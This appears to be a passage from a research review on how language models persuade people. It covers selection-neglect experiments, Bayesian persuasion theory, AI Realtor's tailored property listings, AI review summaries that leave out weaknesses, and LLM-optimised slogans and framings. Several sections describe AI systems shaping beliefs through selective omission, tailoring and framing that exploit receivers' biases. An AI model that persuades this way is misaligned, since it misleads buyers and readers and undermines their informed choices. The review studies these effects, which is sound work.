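Selection neglect looks more promising for a persuader. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants earned money for estimating the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

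Suppose someone guesses "above" and then sees 110, 130, 130 and 150. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so their expected average is 70, and her best estimate is 110. If she ignores them, she says 130.

A comparison group got the same information, but saw each hidden number displayed as 70 or 130, depending on its side. The two groups' final estimates differed substantially, in the direction of the first number. For 60% of participants, the typical answer matched either the correct inference or complete neglect, and few people fell in between.

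The prosecutor with ten clues would therefore face a mixture of judges. If half the judges took his clues at face value and half inferred what was missing, his conviction rate would average about 52%, only a little more than the 49% he could get from Bayesians by committing to a reporting rule.

When Enke made the visible numbers more awkward, people neglected the hidden ones more. The hidden numbers were as easy to work out as before, so difficulty with that arithmetic doesn't explain the neglect. A simple on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half. This suggests that a dense conversation may leave a reader too busy to ask what the chatbot omitted, and that a reminder might help.

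Enke's comparison group is also a good template for testing chatbots. Researchers could show some people the facts a chatbot chose and show others the same facts with a note on what it left out. But readers usually can't deduce what a chatbot left out, so the note would give them new information as well as a reminder.

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect, in a game where people made investment decisions after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. The bias was worse when those other people were more sophisticated. This makes sense if skilled investors avoid bad projects, because the visible results then make the projects a newcomer might pick look better than they are.

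### Four hundred receivers in a persuasion game

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested a problem very close to the prosecutor's. They showed 400 online workers the colour of one ball from an urn that a computer had picked, and asked them to guess whether the urn was X or Y. Workers knew the prior and the contents of both urns, and earned three cents for each correct guess. The imagined sender wanted them to guess X, and the contents of the urns were his signalling scheme.

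Tang and Ho gave one group of workers a prior of 0.4 for X and the other a prior of 0.2. They filled the urns so that drawing a red ball would give Bayesians in both groups the same set of posteriors for X, from 0.2 to 0.9. Whatever their prior, Bayesians would guess Y when the posterior was below 0.5 and X when it was above. Instead, the workers shifted gradually from Y to X as the correct posterior rose, and the two groups behaved differently at the same posterior. A model with noisy choices, distorted probabilities and some random guessing predicted new data with less than half the squared error of a model in which everyone except the random guessers was Bayesian.

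These errors make the sender win less often. At a prior of 0.4, his best scheme against a Bayesian raises her belief to exactly 0.5 after a red ball, and he wins 80% of the time. Against the workers, the best schemes raised the correct posterior to between 0.6 and 0.7. A red ball can then appear at most 67% of the time. Tang and Ho count a win only when the guess follows a red ball, so he can't win more often than that. As in Chen and Lin's theory, the sender has to be more honest when receivers are unreliable.

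### Why a change of mind doesn't prove a bias

None of these receivers had a conversation or read an argument. Experiments on persuasion by language models do use arguments, but they usually measure how far agreement with a claim moves towards the sender's side. Such a shift has at least four possible explanations that involve no error in updating.

The facts may have been new to people and good evidence. A Bayesian would go from 50% to 58% after learning a single fact that is about 1.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Most people know little about most policy questions, so a well-informed advocate could easily give them such a fact in a few minutes.

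The scale may not measure a probability. When someone moves from 50 to 58 on "the government should build more prisons", her answer mixes beliefs about what prisons do with views about what matters. It doesn't mean she thinks anything is 58% likely, and Bayes' rule doesn't limit how that mixture can change.

Participants may be trying to please the researcher. After ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for prisons, they can guess what the study is about. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the control group hasn't had the same hint.

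Finally, people may apply Bayes' rule with false beliefs about the sender, like the reader who mistakes a chatbot assigned to argue one side for a neutral adviser. An operator can benefit from her mistake, but telling her about the chatbot's instructions would correct it without changing how she reasons.

Work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock also supports treating persuasion as reasonable learning. He argues that people with opposing views tend to move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they get the same information, which he calls persuasion in parallel. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this for people who disagree about the conclusion but agree about the strength of the evidence. For example, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a sceptic from 30% to 39% and a supporter from 70% to 78%. If people mainly defended the side they were already on, the sceptic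 would stay at 30% or drop below it.

So it is sensible to start by assuming that a persuasive message taught people something. But parallel movement doesn't prove this, because several biases also produce it. If both readers over-react with *a* = 2, the sceptic goes to 49% and the supporter to 84%. Readers who ignore what the sender left out would also move together. Coppock's pattern is evidence against the idea that people refuse to learn from the other side, but a persuader can exploit people's biases without that refusal.

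### Does belief follow a coin toss?

A better test is to choose the chatbot's side by coin flip and tell receivers so. The side it argues is then no evidence about the truth, so Bayes plausibility applies to each side separately. A Bayesian's belief, averaged over everything the chatbot might say for that side, should equal her prior. Her belief rises when the chatbot has strong facts and falls when it can find only weak ones.

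The prosecutor with ten clues shows how large the difference can be. He always argues for guilt, and the prior is 0.3.

| Judge | Average belief in guilt, innocent defendants | Average belief in guilt, guilty defendants | Average over all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers what is missing | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Takes clues at face value | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The careful judge moves towards the truth on average in both kinds of case, even though the prosecutor is arguing for the wrong answer in one of them. This is true of Bayesians generally. Let *p* be her prior for the true state and $\mu$ her posterior for it. In that state, a message that leaves her at $\mu$ is $\mu/p$ times as common as it is overall, so her average posterior there is

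$$\frac{E[\mu^2]}{p}\ge\frac{(E[\mu])^2}{p}=p$$

If chatbots instructed to argue for false claims reliably move people away from the truth, those people either don't update like Bayesians or have inaccurate beliefs about the chatbots.

Researchers need to use many questions, because the available facts on any one of them may mislead. They also need answers that are real probabilities, and a mix of true and false claims that matches what receivers expect. If receivers expect half the claims to be true but 80% are, a good reasoner's average belief should rise. Researchers should also have the model argue both sides of every question. A general pull towards 50%, such as the one base-rate neglect produces, looks like persuasion when the model argues one side and resistance when it argues the other, so averaging the two cancels it.

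Even a well-run version of the experiment would not rule out one alternative explanation, which is that receivers may know about the coin but underestimate how well a language model can argue for something false. Practice rounds that reveal the right answers would give them a chance to learn this.

### Do receivers lose by listening?

A Bayesian who understands the sender can't do worse on average by listening. Researchers can therefore pay people for accurate answers, show the message to a random half, and compare average earnings. If the people who saw the message earn less, the sender has made them worse off on average, which he couldn't do to such a Bayesian. The over-reacting judge in the earlier table would earn clearly less after seeing the message.

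This comparison avoids the problem of the agreement scale because participants are paid directly for accuracy, which also gives them a reason not to say what they think the researcher wants. But the payment rule must make honest answers the most profitable. Augenblick and colleagues did this by letting a participant's stated probability determine her chance of winning a large bonus. The researchers also have to know the right answers, which rules out most political opinions. And they mustn't choose questions because the evidence on them is misleading.

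A loss is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, but misplaced trust can cause one as easily as bad reasoning can, so researchers should tell receivers about the sender's aim here too. The absence of a loss is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The original prosecutor raises convictions from zero to 60% but leaves the judge exactly as accurate as she would be without his investigation, and an under-reacting judge is biased but still gains from it. Payment may also make people more careful than they are in ordinary use, so an experiment could understate the harm there.

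### Does belief respond to the quality of the evidence?

A Bayesian changes her beliefs more after stronger evidence and not at all after an uninformative message. Researchers can test whether people do the same by varying how informative a claim is while keeping its wording, length and tone the same. If a statistic from a source that is right 90% of the time shifts people's beliefs no more than the same statistic from a source that is right 55% of the time, they are responding to something other than its evidential value.

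People do respond to the quality of evidence when they can see it. In the card experiments, perceived strength rose steadily with true strength, and when the two decks were identical, so the card carried no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. Tang and Ho's comparison of two priors is a variation on the same test, since it measures whether people who should hold the same belief act alike.

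The test assumes that receivers can tell how good the evidence is. Comparing true claims with false ones isn't enough, because a Bayesian who can't tell a fabricated figure from a real one has to respond to both in the same way, based on how often such figures are real. Researchers should therefore tell receivers how reliable the source is, or give them a way to check.

A muted response to evidence isn't necessarily foolish. In Augenblick and colleagues' theory, someone who applies Bayes' rule to her own rough estimate of how strong the evidence is will overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. A persuader who knew this could still gain by offering her weak evidence when he only needs to shift her belief a little. The test can therefore show that a persuader could take advantage of how she updates without showing that she reasons badly from the information she has.

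When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can look at how much beliefs move over time. Augenblick and colleagues used this method on market prices. A Bayesian changes her mind only because she is learning something, so her expected squared movement must equal the expected fall in her uncertainty:

$$E[(\mu-p)^2]=p(1-p)-E[\mu(1-\mu)]$$

In the original investigation, the Bayesian judge's movement and her fall in uncertainty both average 0.06. A judge who over-reacts with *a* = 2 goes to 0.7 after a "guilty" result. Her movement averages 0.132, but her uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.084. Researchers could make the same comparison for conversations about future events if they asked people for probabilities after each message. They would have to allow for careless answers, because random reporting errors also count as movement.

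## What can a model gain by choosing true facts to suit the receiver?

A property listing can persuade even when every line is accurate, because the seller chooses which facts to include. Estate agents learn how to choose them by experience. In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) automated this selection and tested the results on people who know the Chicago housing market.

### How AI Realtor picks its selling points

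The system starts from a home's raw attributes, such as its price, floor area and year of construction. Buyers respond to broader descriptions, such as "bright room" or "convenient transportation", which Wu and colleagues call features. No database records whether a home counts as bright, so they set out to learn how human agents infer features from attributes. They used about 50,000 listings from 30 of the largest US cities, collected from the property site Zillow in April 2024.

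A language model extracted 112,688 keywords from the agents' descriptions. Wu and colleagues merged variants, dropped any keyword that appeared in fewer than 50 descriptions, and had a second model arrange the remaining 1,114 into a hierarchy, which people then checked. A language model then marked which features each agent had claimed for each home. Finally, Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict those claims from the attributes alone, using only listings that many viewers had liked.

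For a home with attributes $x$, the network gives each feature $j$ a score $s_j(x)$ between 0 and 1. The score is roughly the probability that an agent would claim the feature for such a home, which can differ from the probability that the home has it. On listings it had not seen, the network predicted about 69% of the labels correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer for each feature and about 59% for asking a language model directly.

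Three rules then decide what to stress:

- A feature is marketable if its score is at least 0.5. Wu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that best matched human labels.
- The buyer rates how much each feature matters to her, from 1 to 5. The system adds $0.01\,(r_j-2)$ to the score, where $r_j$ is her rating, and passes on the ten features with the highest totals.
- A marketable feature counts as rare if the home ranks in the top 30% for it within some comparison group, such as the neighbourhood, the postcode, the city or the ten most similar listings.

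A language model, GPT-4o in the main version, writes the description from the raw attributes and the chosen features.

The second rule has very little effect, because the highest rating adds only 0.03 to a score and the lowest subtracts 0.01. The buyer's wishes can therefore only reorder features that were nearly tied. Most of the tailoring probably happens in the writing. One description calls a condo "perfectly situated for a single mother seeking convenience and safety", which no reordering of features would produce.

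Under the third rule, the system can pick any group in which a home ranks in the top 30%. A home has a 30% chance of doing so in any one group, but with four groups, its chance of doing so in at least one is between 30% and 76%, depending on how much the groups overlap. A buyer who reads that a feature is rare "in similarly priced listings" can't see how many other comparisons the system tried.

The 0.5 threshold also departs from standard persuasion theory, in which a sender who wants a claim to carry partial information makes it at random, with a probability that depends on the state. AI Realtor always treats a feature as marketable once its score reaches 0.5. Wu and colleagues reason that their descriptions are a tiny share of all listings and so won't change what buyers take the words to mean. If so, buyers interpret the words by a different rule from the one the sender uses.

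The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose agents would call half of all homes bright 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. When an ordinary agent calls a home bright, it has a 64% chance of being in the brighter half. If AI Realtor uses the word for every home that passes the threshold, and both halves pass, the word gives no information and the right answer is 50%. If agents would instead call the second half bright only 10% of the time, and only the brighter half passes, the usual reading gives 90% but the right answer is 100%. Wu and colleagues use the theory only to guide the design and don't claim that their system signals optimally.

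### What the home buyers preferred

Wu and colleagues recruited about 100 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. All lived in Illinois, knew Chicago's housing market and had to pass a quiz on reading listings. Participants first described what they wanted, then rated five listings and the importance of individual features. Next, they compared ten pairs of descriptions. For each pair, they saw one home's photographs and basic facts, read both descriptions without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they preferred.

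Wu and colleagues scored the writers with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A writer rated $d$ points above another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the comparisons between them.

| Writer | Elo rating | Wins against human agents that the ratings imply |
|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 947 | |
| GPT-4o given all the attributes | 1052 | 65% |
| AI Realtor with marketable features only | 1151 | 76% |
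| Full AI Realtor | 1318 | 89% |

Wu and colleagues report a 70% win rate for the full system over human agents, well below the 89% that the ratings imply. The 70% figure is probably the better guide, because the ratings use results against every writer in the test, including some deliberately dull ones.

The learned features added 99 points to plain GPT-4o's score. Personalisation and rare features together added another 167. Wu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual steps, because not every added module brings a statistically significant gain.

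Better prose doesn't seem to explain the result. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote the human agents' descriptions for clarity and style. AI Realtor won 254 comparisons against these rewrites, lost 51 and tied 31, so it won 83% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But GPT-4o had only the facts the agent had chosen and knew nothing about the buyer, so the test can't show whether AI Realtor won by choosing better facts or by knowing the buyer.

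AI Realtor's descriptions also scored well on accuracy. GPT-4o compared the stated attributes with the listing data, and three graduate students repeated the check by hand. On facts that have to be exactly right, such as the number of bathrooms, AI Realtor scored higher than the human agents, who tended to round in their own favour (one described 1,828 square feet as "nearly 2,000"). On looser facts, such as the address, it scored about the same.

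The accuracy score can't detect selective emphasis, though, because it averages only over the attributes that a description mentions. A listing could omit a tiny floor area without lowering its score. The score also excludes claims about ambience or rarity, which account for much of a listing's persuasive effect.

Nobody in the experiment viewed, bid for or bought a home. The buyers also read both descriptions before choosing. A Bayesian buyer would by then hold a single belief about the home, based on both texts, so her choice would show which text she liked better, not how much either had changed her belief. Some buyers gave reasons of taste. One rejected an agent's all-caps description because it felt like being yelled at, and another called AI Realtor's claim that a condo was in the top 2% for amenities "nonsense".

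Wu and colleagues also built a task in which each listing has one description and buyers pick the listings that interest them. This task is closer to what a seller cares about, but the ratings above come from the paired comparisons.

### Better matching or unnoticed omissions?

A tailored listing could attract more buyers for two reasons. It may tell each buyer what she most wants to know, which is useful even to a perfect Bayesian. Or the seller may benefit from the buyer's selection neglect, as the prosecutor with ten clues did.

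Suppose a buyer needs parking and will visit a home if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it has parking. Sellers mention only what a home has. A generic description has room for just 30% of the home's good points, while a description tailored to her always mentions parking if there is any.

| Buyer | Visits after generic descriptions | Visits after tailored descriptions |
|---|---|---|
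| Bayesian, 30% of homes have parking | 9% | 30% |
| Bayesian, 60% of homes have parking | 100% | 60% |
| Ignores omissions, 60% of homes have parking | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, tailoring more than triples the visits, and none of them is wasted. The seller and the buyer both gain without anyone making a mistake.

In the second row, the seller gets fewer visits by tailoring. If a generic description doesn't mention parking, the Bayesian still thinks there is a 51% chance that the home has some, because the writer may have run out of room, but if the description was written for her, she knows there is none. A buyer who ignores omissions doesn't make this inference, and makes wasted trips to the 40% of homes that have no parking.

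So we can test whether a buyer accounts for the selection of facts by looking at cases where the tailored text omits something she asked for. A buyer who reads the text as a Bayesian would loses interest. If she stays interested, she is either neglecting the selection or unaware that the system knew what she wanted. Choices between two descriptions of the same home can't show whether buyers account for the selection.

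Tailoring can also leave a Bayesian worse off than a generic message would, by giving her only as much evidence as it takes to persuade her. Suppose half of all judges convict when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5 and the other half when it reaches 0.9, with the usual prior of 0.3. A prosecutor who must run the same investigation for everyone does best by aiming at 0.9, and wins 33% of the time with both kinds of judge. If he knows which judge he faces, he can aim at 0.5 with the lenient ones and win 60% of the time with them, which raises his average to 47%. The lenient judges reach the right verdict 97% of the time with the generic investigation but only 70% with the tailored one. They do no worse than if they had ignored him, but they no longer benefit from the stronger evidence he had to produce for the strict judges.

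### Summaries of customer reviews

AI-written summaries of customer reviews make omission easier to study, because researchers can compare the summary with everything it might have included.

AI summaries of reviews may make a product look better than the reviews do, but this isn't settled. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) found that AI summaries of hotel reviews on Tripadvisor were more positive than the reviews themselves. The trade site PhocusWire reports that Tripadvisor has also been accused of playing down guests' concerns in its summaries. But *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) points out that Quan and Shen's analysis covers 905 hotels, one dataset and one summarising model, and asks whether the result depends on how they measured tone.

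Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, got a different result for summaries of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. Three of the four models they tested changed the overall tone in about 15% of summaries, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, did so in 35%. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Two models made the tone more favourable about as often as less favourable, while the other two made it less favourable more often. All four models were small or dated, so these results may not apply to current systems.

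Even so, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the published version of the same work, reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. A summary is shorter than the review, is worded differently and contains fewer facts, and any of these differences could explain the result.

Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, followed 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024 and also found that summaries increased purchases. The increase was larger for products with higher ratings, as one would expect if summaries helped shoppers find good products. But shoppers may still have failed to consider what the summaries left out.

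The best test of omission so far is a field experiment on a car-shopping site in Asia. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no review summary. The others saw either a balanced summary of strengths and weaknesses or a summary of strengths only. Each kind of summary was either unlabeled, credited to a human editor, or labeled as AI-generated. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so shoppers had good reason to pay attention.

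| Label | Content | Dealer appointments, as a share of cars viewed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | | 2.49% | 60 |
| None | Balanced | 2.51% | 70 |
| None | Strengths only | 2.70% | 85 |
| Human editor | Balanced | 2.41% | 97 |
| Human editor | Strengths only | 2.70% | 110 |
| AI | Balanced | 2.97% | 38 |
| AI | Strengths only | 2.47% | 87 |

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised appointments from 2.51% to 2.70%. This difference is small but statistically significant, while the difference in purchases could be chance. With the AI label, the effect on appointments reversed. Averaged over the three labels, appointment rates were almost identical, at 2.63% for balanced summaries and 2.62% for strengths-only summaries. People who saw strengths-only summaries made 282 purchases, compared with 205 for balanced summaries, but most of that gap comes from the group that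 saw balanced summaries with an AI label, which made only 38 purchases. Without the two AI-labelled groups, the gap is 195 to 167, which could well be chance.

Holtz recommends pooling the groups in roughly this way. He also warns that with so many groups, some differences will look significant by chance, and that the raw comparisons don't account for correlations in the data.

Even a clear increase in appointments wouldn't prove selection neglect. A Bayesian who knows that a site never lists weaknesses may also visit more dealers, because the summaries no longer rule any cars out. But a shopper who neglects selection takes the praise at face value, so she should find the car worse than she expected more often than the Bayesian does. The unlabelled groups showed no sign of this, with 4.0 purchases per 100 appointments for balanced summaries and 4.4 for strengths only. Purchases are a crude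 measure of disappointment, though, because someone who never learns about a weakness may buy the car and regret it later.

Placement has a clearer effect than omission. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people the Amazon pages for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. After the product description, half saw the AI summary followed by four user reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers rewrote the summaries by hand so that the positive and negative versions covered the same points with opposite verdicts.

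On average, a summary shifted people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the summary leaned. The shift was about half a point larger when the summary came before the reviews than after them. The influence of the reviews hardly depended on their position.

Everyone ended up with the same information, so a Bayesian's final rating shouldn't depend on the order in which she read it, even if she reasonably expected a summary to add little after the reviews. The participants' ratings did depend on the order, so a platform can gain by putting its own summary at the top of the page. This departs from Bayes' rule, but it involves the order of the information rather than leaving any out. The participants consistently rated the user reviews as more helpful.

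### Does personal data make a message more persuasive?

In AI Realtor, buyers told the system what they wanted. Most research on personalised persuasion gives the model less direct information, such as a person's age, politics or personality, and the results conflict.

The best-known positive result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people debated assigned topics online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant agreed with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. If a human opponent succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time.

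That figure measures the combined advantage of being GPT-4 and having the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Without the data, GPT-4 did not clearly beat the human debaters, which suggests that the data helped. But the difference between a clear result and an unclear one can be due to chance, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

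Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested single messages in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024). ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit a particular personality, ideology or set of moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the tailored messages influenced people more than untailored ones. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes ChatGPT's personality-tailored ads as more persuasive, and reports that they sometimes raised how much people were willing to pay.

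Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, found no such advantage. They fed each person's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt as the experiment ran and compared the resulting messages with ones that GPT-4 wrote without the details. With 8,587 participants, the messages were persuasive overall, but the tailored ones weren't significantly more so. (The large study of political conversations discussed later also found that personalisation mattered little.)

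| Study | What the model knew | Format | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Debate | Human debaters | 81% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, ideology or values | One message | Untailored messages | Tailored messages more influential |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | One message | GPT-4 without the data | No significant gain |
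| Wu and colleagues | Stated preferences | One description | Human agents | Preferred 70% of the time |

The findings conflict partly because studies use different comparisons. A model can beat human writers without gaining anything from personal data, because it writes better or knows more. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that models outperform people in donation appeals across levels of personalisation, so their lead there doesn't depend on tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that models match people at personalisation and surpass them at persuasion. To measure what personal data add, researchers have to give the same model the same task with and without the data, and make the generic version as good as they can. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that large studies have found little added value from personal data over strong generic prompts.

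The gain also depends on how well the seller's data predict what the buyer wants. In the parking example, knowing what she wants raises visits from 9% of homes to 30%. If the seller can only guess from her age and income, his description covers parking 40% of the time instead of 30%, and visits rise only from 9% to 12%. When nearly every buyer wants the same thing, a good generic description already mentions it, so tailoring adds little. The best argument for a policy may likewise be much the same for everyone, because people with opposing views tend to respond similarly to the same information, as Coppock argues.

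Personality could be more useful than demographics, since it may predict which benefits or tone someone likes. However, changing only a message's tone to suit an extravert gives her no new evidence, so if the new version persuades her better, the gain comes from framing rather than from better-matched facts.

Studies also measure different outcomes. Matz and colleagues relied heavily on participants' ratings of the messages, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured agreement with the policies. People can like a message more without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments on charitable giving. Changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

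Sample size is another reason to be cautious about the positive results. If answers typically fall about 25 points from the average on a 100-point scale, researchers need roughly 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain from tailoring. With 400 in each group, they can reliably detect only gains of about five points or more. Small studies will therefore miss most modest effects, and those that do detect one will tend to overstate it.

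The difference between single messages and conversations explains less of the variation in results than one might expect. Matz and colleagues and Hackenburg and Margetts disagree although both used single messages, and the clearest gain from demographic data comes from a debate, where a profile should in principle matter less. A person who objects to a proposal's cost tells the model what worries her, and the model can answer that objection without her profile. Even the "generic" chatbot in such an experiment therefore tailors its arguments to some extent.

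## Can wording alone move beliefs when the facts stay the same?

In standard persuasion theory, a message matters only because it is more likely to be sent in some states of the world than in others, so its wording makes no difference. *Framing and Signaling* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues) illustrates this with a Nike advertisement that credibly conveys the quality of a shoe. A Bayesian should respond the same way whether the slogan is "Just Do It" or "Wear Nike".

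Firms that pay for slogans evidently expect wording alone to move beliefs. They used to need focus groups to find a good slogan, but a language model can write many versions and estimate how people would react to each.

### A framing that sets the prior

Dütting and colleagues add a first step to the standard model, in which the sender chooses a framing, such as a slogan or a way of describing the case. He chooses it before he knows the state and uses it whatever the state turns out to be. The framing gives the receiver a prior, which may differ from the true one. The sender then uses a signalling scheme, as in the standard model, and the receiver applies Bayes' rule to his message, starting from this prior.

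Signalling alone can't change the average of a Bayesian's beliefs, which has to equal her prior. Framing changes the prior itself, so her belief starts closer to the threshold and the sender needs weaker evidence to move it there.

Suppose the prosecutor's way of describing the case lifts the judge's prior from 0.30 to 0.35, although still only 30% of defendants are guilty. Her odds of guilt are now 35 to 65. His investigation can therefore return "guilty" for 35/65 of innocent defendants, or 54%, where it could previously do so for only 43%. His conviction rate rises from 60% to

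$$0.3+0.7\times\frac{0.35}{0.65}\approx 0.68$$

When the judge convicts, she thinks the defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, but the true chance is 44%. She now reaches the right verdict 62% of the time, compared with 70% if she acquitted everyone. Listening can't reduce the accuracy of a Bayesian with the correct prior in this way.

| Judge's prior after the framing | Convictions from framing alone | Convictions with the best scheme | Correct verdicts with that scheme |
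|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no effect) | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.32 | 0% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 68% | 62% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 77% | 53% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 87% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Without an investigation, the framing has no effect on the verdict until it raises the judge's prior to 0.5. With an investigation, even a small shift increases convictions. Each percentage point added to her prior raises the conviction rate by about 1.5 points at first, and by more as her prior rises.

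The judge would struggle to notice this from the results alone. With a prior of 0.35, she expects the investigation to return "guilty" in 70% of cases, and it does so in 68%. She would need to see well over a thousand cases to detect the difference.

A framing can also backfire. If it lowered her prior to 0.25, the prosecutor's best conviction rate would fall to 53%. But a sender who can always use neutral wording never does worse than with signalling alone. He also gains nothing by choosing between framings at random, because his average payoff can't exceed the payoff from the best one.

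### When the sender can change only the words

Sometimes the sender can't redesign its scheme. A brand may have committed to a pricing policy for several years, or a regulator may dictate what the brand must disclose. The sender can then change only the framing, but even a tiny change may have a large effect.

In Dütting and colleagues' example, the true probability of guilt is 0.33, and the prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps "innocent" and "guilty", but the numbers are correct only this way round.) His recommendation doubles the judge's odds of guilt. This raises her belief from 0.33 to 0.496, below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she acquits everyone and his payoff is 0. If the framing raises her prior to 1/3, the same recommendation brings her belief to 0.5. She then convicts whenever he recommends it, and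 his payoff increases to about 0.66.

The jump comes more from the badly chosen scheme than from the wording. If the prosecutor could redesign the scheme, he would recommend conviction for 49% of innocent defendants instead of 50% and get his 66% without any framing.

Still, such jumps are normal when the scheme is fixed. Dütting and colleagues prove that they occur for almost any payoffs if at least one message can occur in every state. The exceptions are very revealing schemes, in which every message rules out some state. Lin (2026) explains in *Non-Bayesian Information Design* that a small change in wording moves the prior, and therefore the posterior, only a little, but the receiver's action can switch suddenly and change the sender's payoff with it.

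If the sender chooses the framing and the scheme together, his best payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's prior, as in the table. When the framing is slightly weaker, he makes up for it with slightly better evidence. The theorem requires that the receiver still assigns every state a nonzero probability.

### How hard is it to find the best framing?

Dütting and colleagues also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed scheme is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. Getting as close as one likes to the best payoff is also NP-hard, even if words could produce any belief.

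Choosing a framing is difficult when there are many states and many messages. With 30 messages and two possible responses to each, there are more than a billion combinations. The receiver's prior affects all 30 responses, so a framing that improves her response to one message may worsen her response to another.

The search is easier when the sender also chooses the scheme. He can then adapt his messages to each prior, and a fast standard method finds the best scheme for any given prior. Dütting and colleagues' algorithm applies this method to a coarse grid of priors. It is slower than algorithms computer scientists usually call efficient, but much faster than checking every possibility. It also assumes that the receiver will follow recommendations that are slightly worse for her than her best option. Researchers do not yet know how hard the exact problem is.

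These results give receivers little protection. NP-hardness applies to finding the best framing in the worst case, but most persuaders would settle for a good one. A sender with 500 slogans can evaluate each in turn, whether or not his scheme is fixed. To do so, he needs to know what belief each slogan would produce, which Dütting and colleagues estimate with a language model.

### Slogans for an outdoor brand

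The advertising study concerns a fictional clothing brand, Himalaya, based on Patagonia. Himalaya wants to sell a new line of outerwear to shoppers who care more about looks than technical performance. A product can be trendy or merely practical, and durable or not, which makes four states. The framing consists of a slogan of up to 10 words and a description of up to 100. The brand then signals through its discounts.

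One model writes a slogan and description. A second model, playing the target shopper, reads them and gives a probability for each of the four states. A program then calculates the best discount scheme for those beliefs and the brand's resulting payoff. Another model call rates the text for accuracy and good language. The total score is the payoff multiplied by this quality rating. The first model receives the total score and the shopper's reasoning, then writes a new version.

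In the later version of the paper, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each revised Patagonia's real slogan and product description into text that scored higher. Claude made bolder changes between rounds and scored better, with the slogan "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." GPT-5.2 mostly made light edits and ended with "Where style meets substance." Dütting and colleagues caution that this doesn't show Patagonia advertises badly, since its own text probably suits its existing customers.

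The shopper model's estimates were checked against pairwise comparisons by 55 people, but these people judged only Patagonia's existing text. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model judges an ordinary advertisement as people do. It might still misjudge text that another model has tuned to score well with it. The first version of the paper didn't test its optimised slogan on people either.

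The first version did, however, test another kind of optimised text in a second case study. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the profile of an estate agent, Jeremy, for two fictional house-hunters. Henry loves the outdoors and wants a cheap, low-maintenance home, and Lilly is moving to the suburbs with three children and a dog. For Lilly, the new profile raised Jeremy's estimated payoff from 0.33 to 0.42. If words could produce any belief, his payoff could have reached at most 0.46.

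Dütting and colleagues then recruited 50 Americans through Prolific and asked what the house-hunter would believe about the homes Jeremy shows. In Henry's case, the optimised profile made people think good, cheap homes were more likely and bad, expensive ones less likely, as the model had predicted. Lilly's case showed a similar trend. But the shifts were smaller than the model's, and people's answers varied more.

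So the direction was right, though participants were guessing what someone else would believe, and nobody chose a home.

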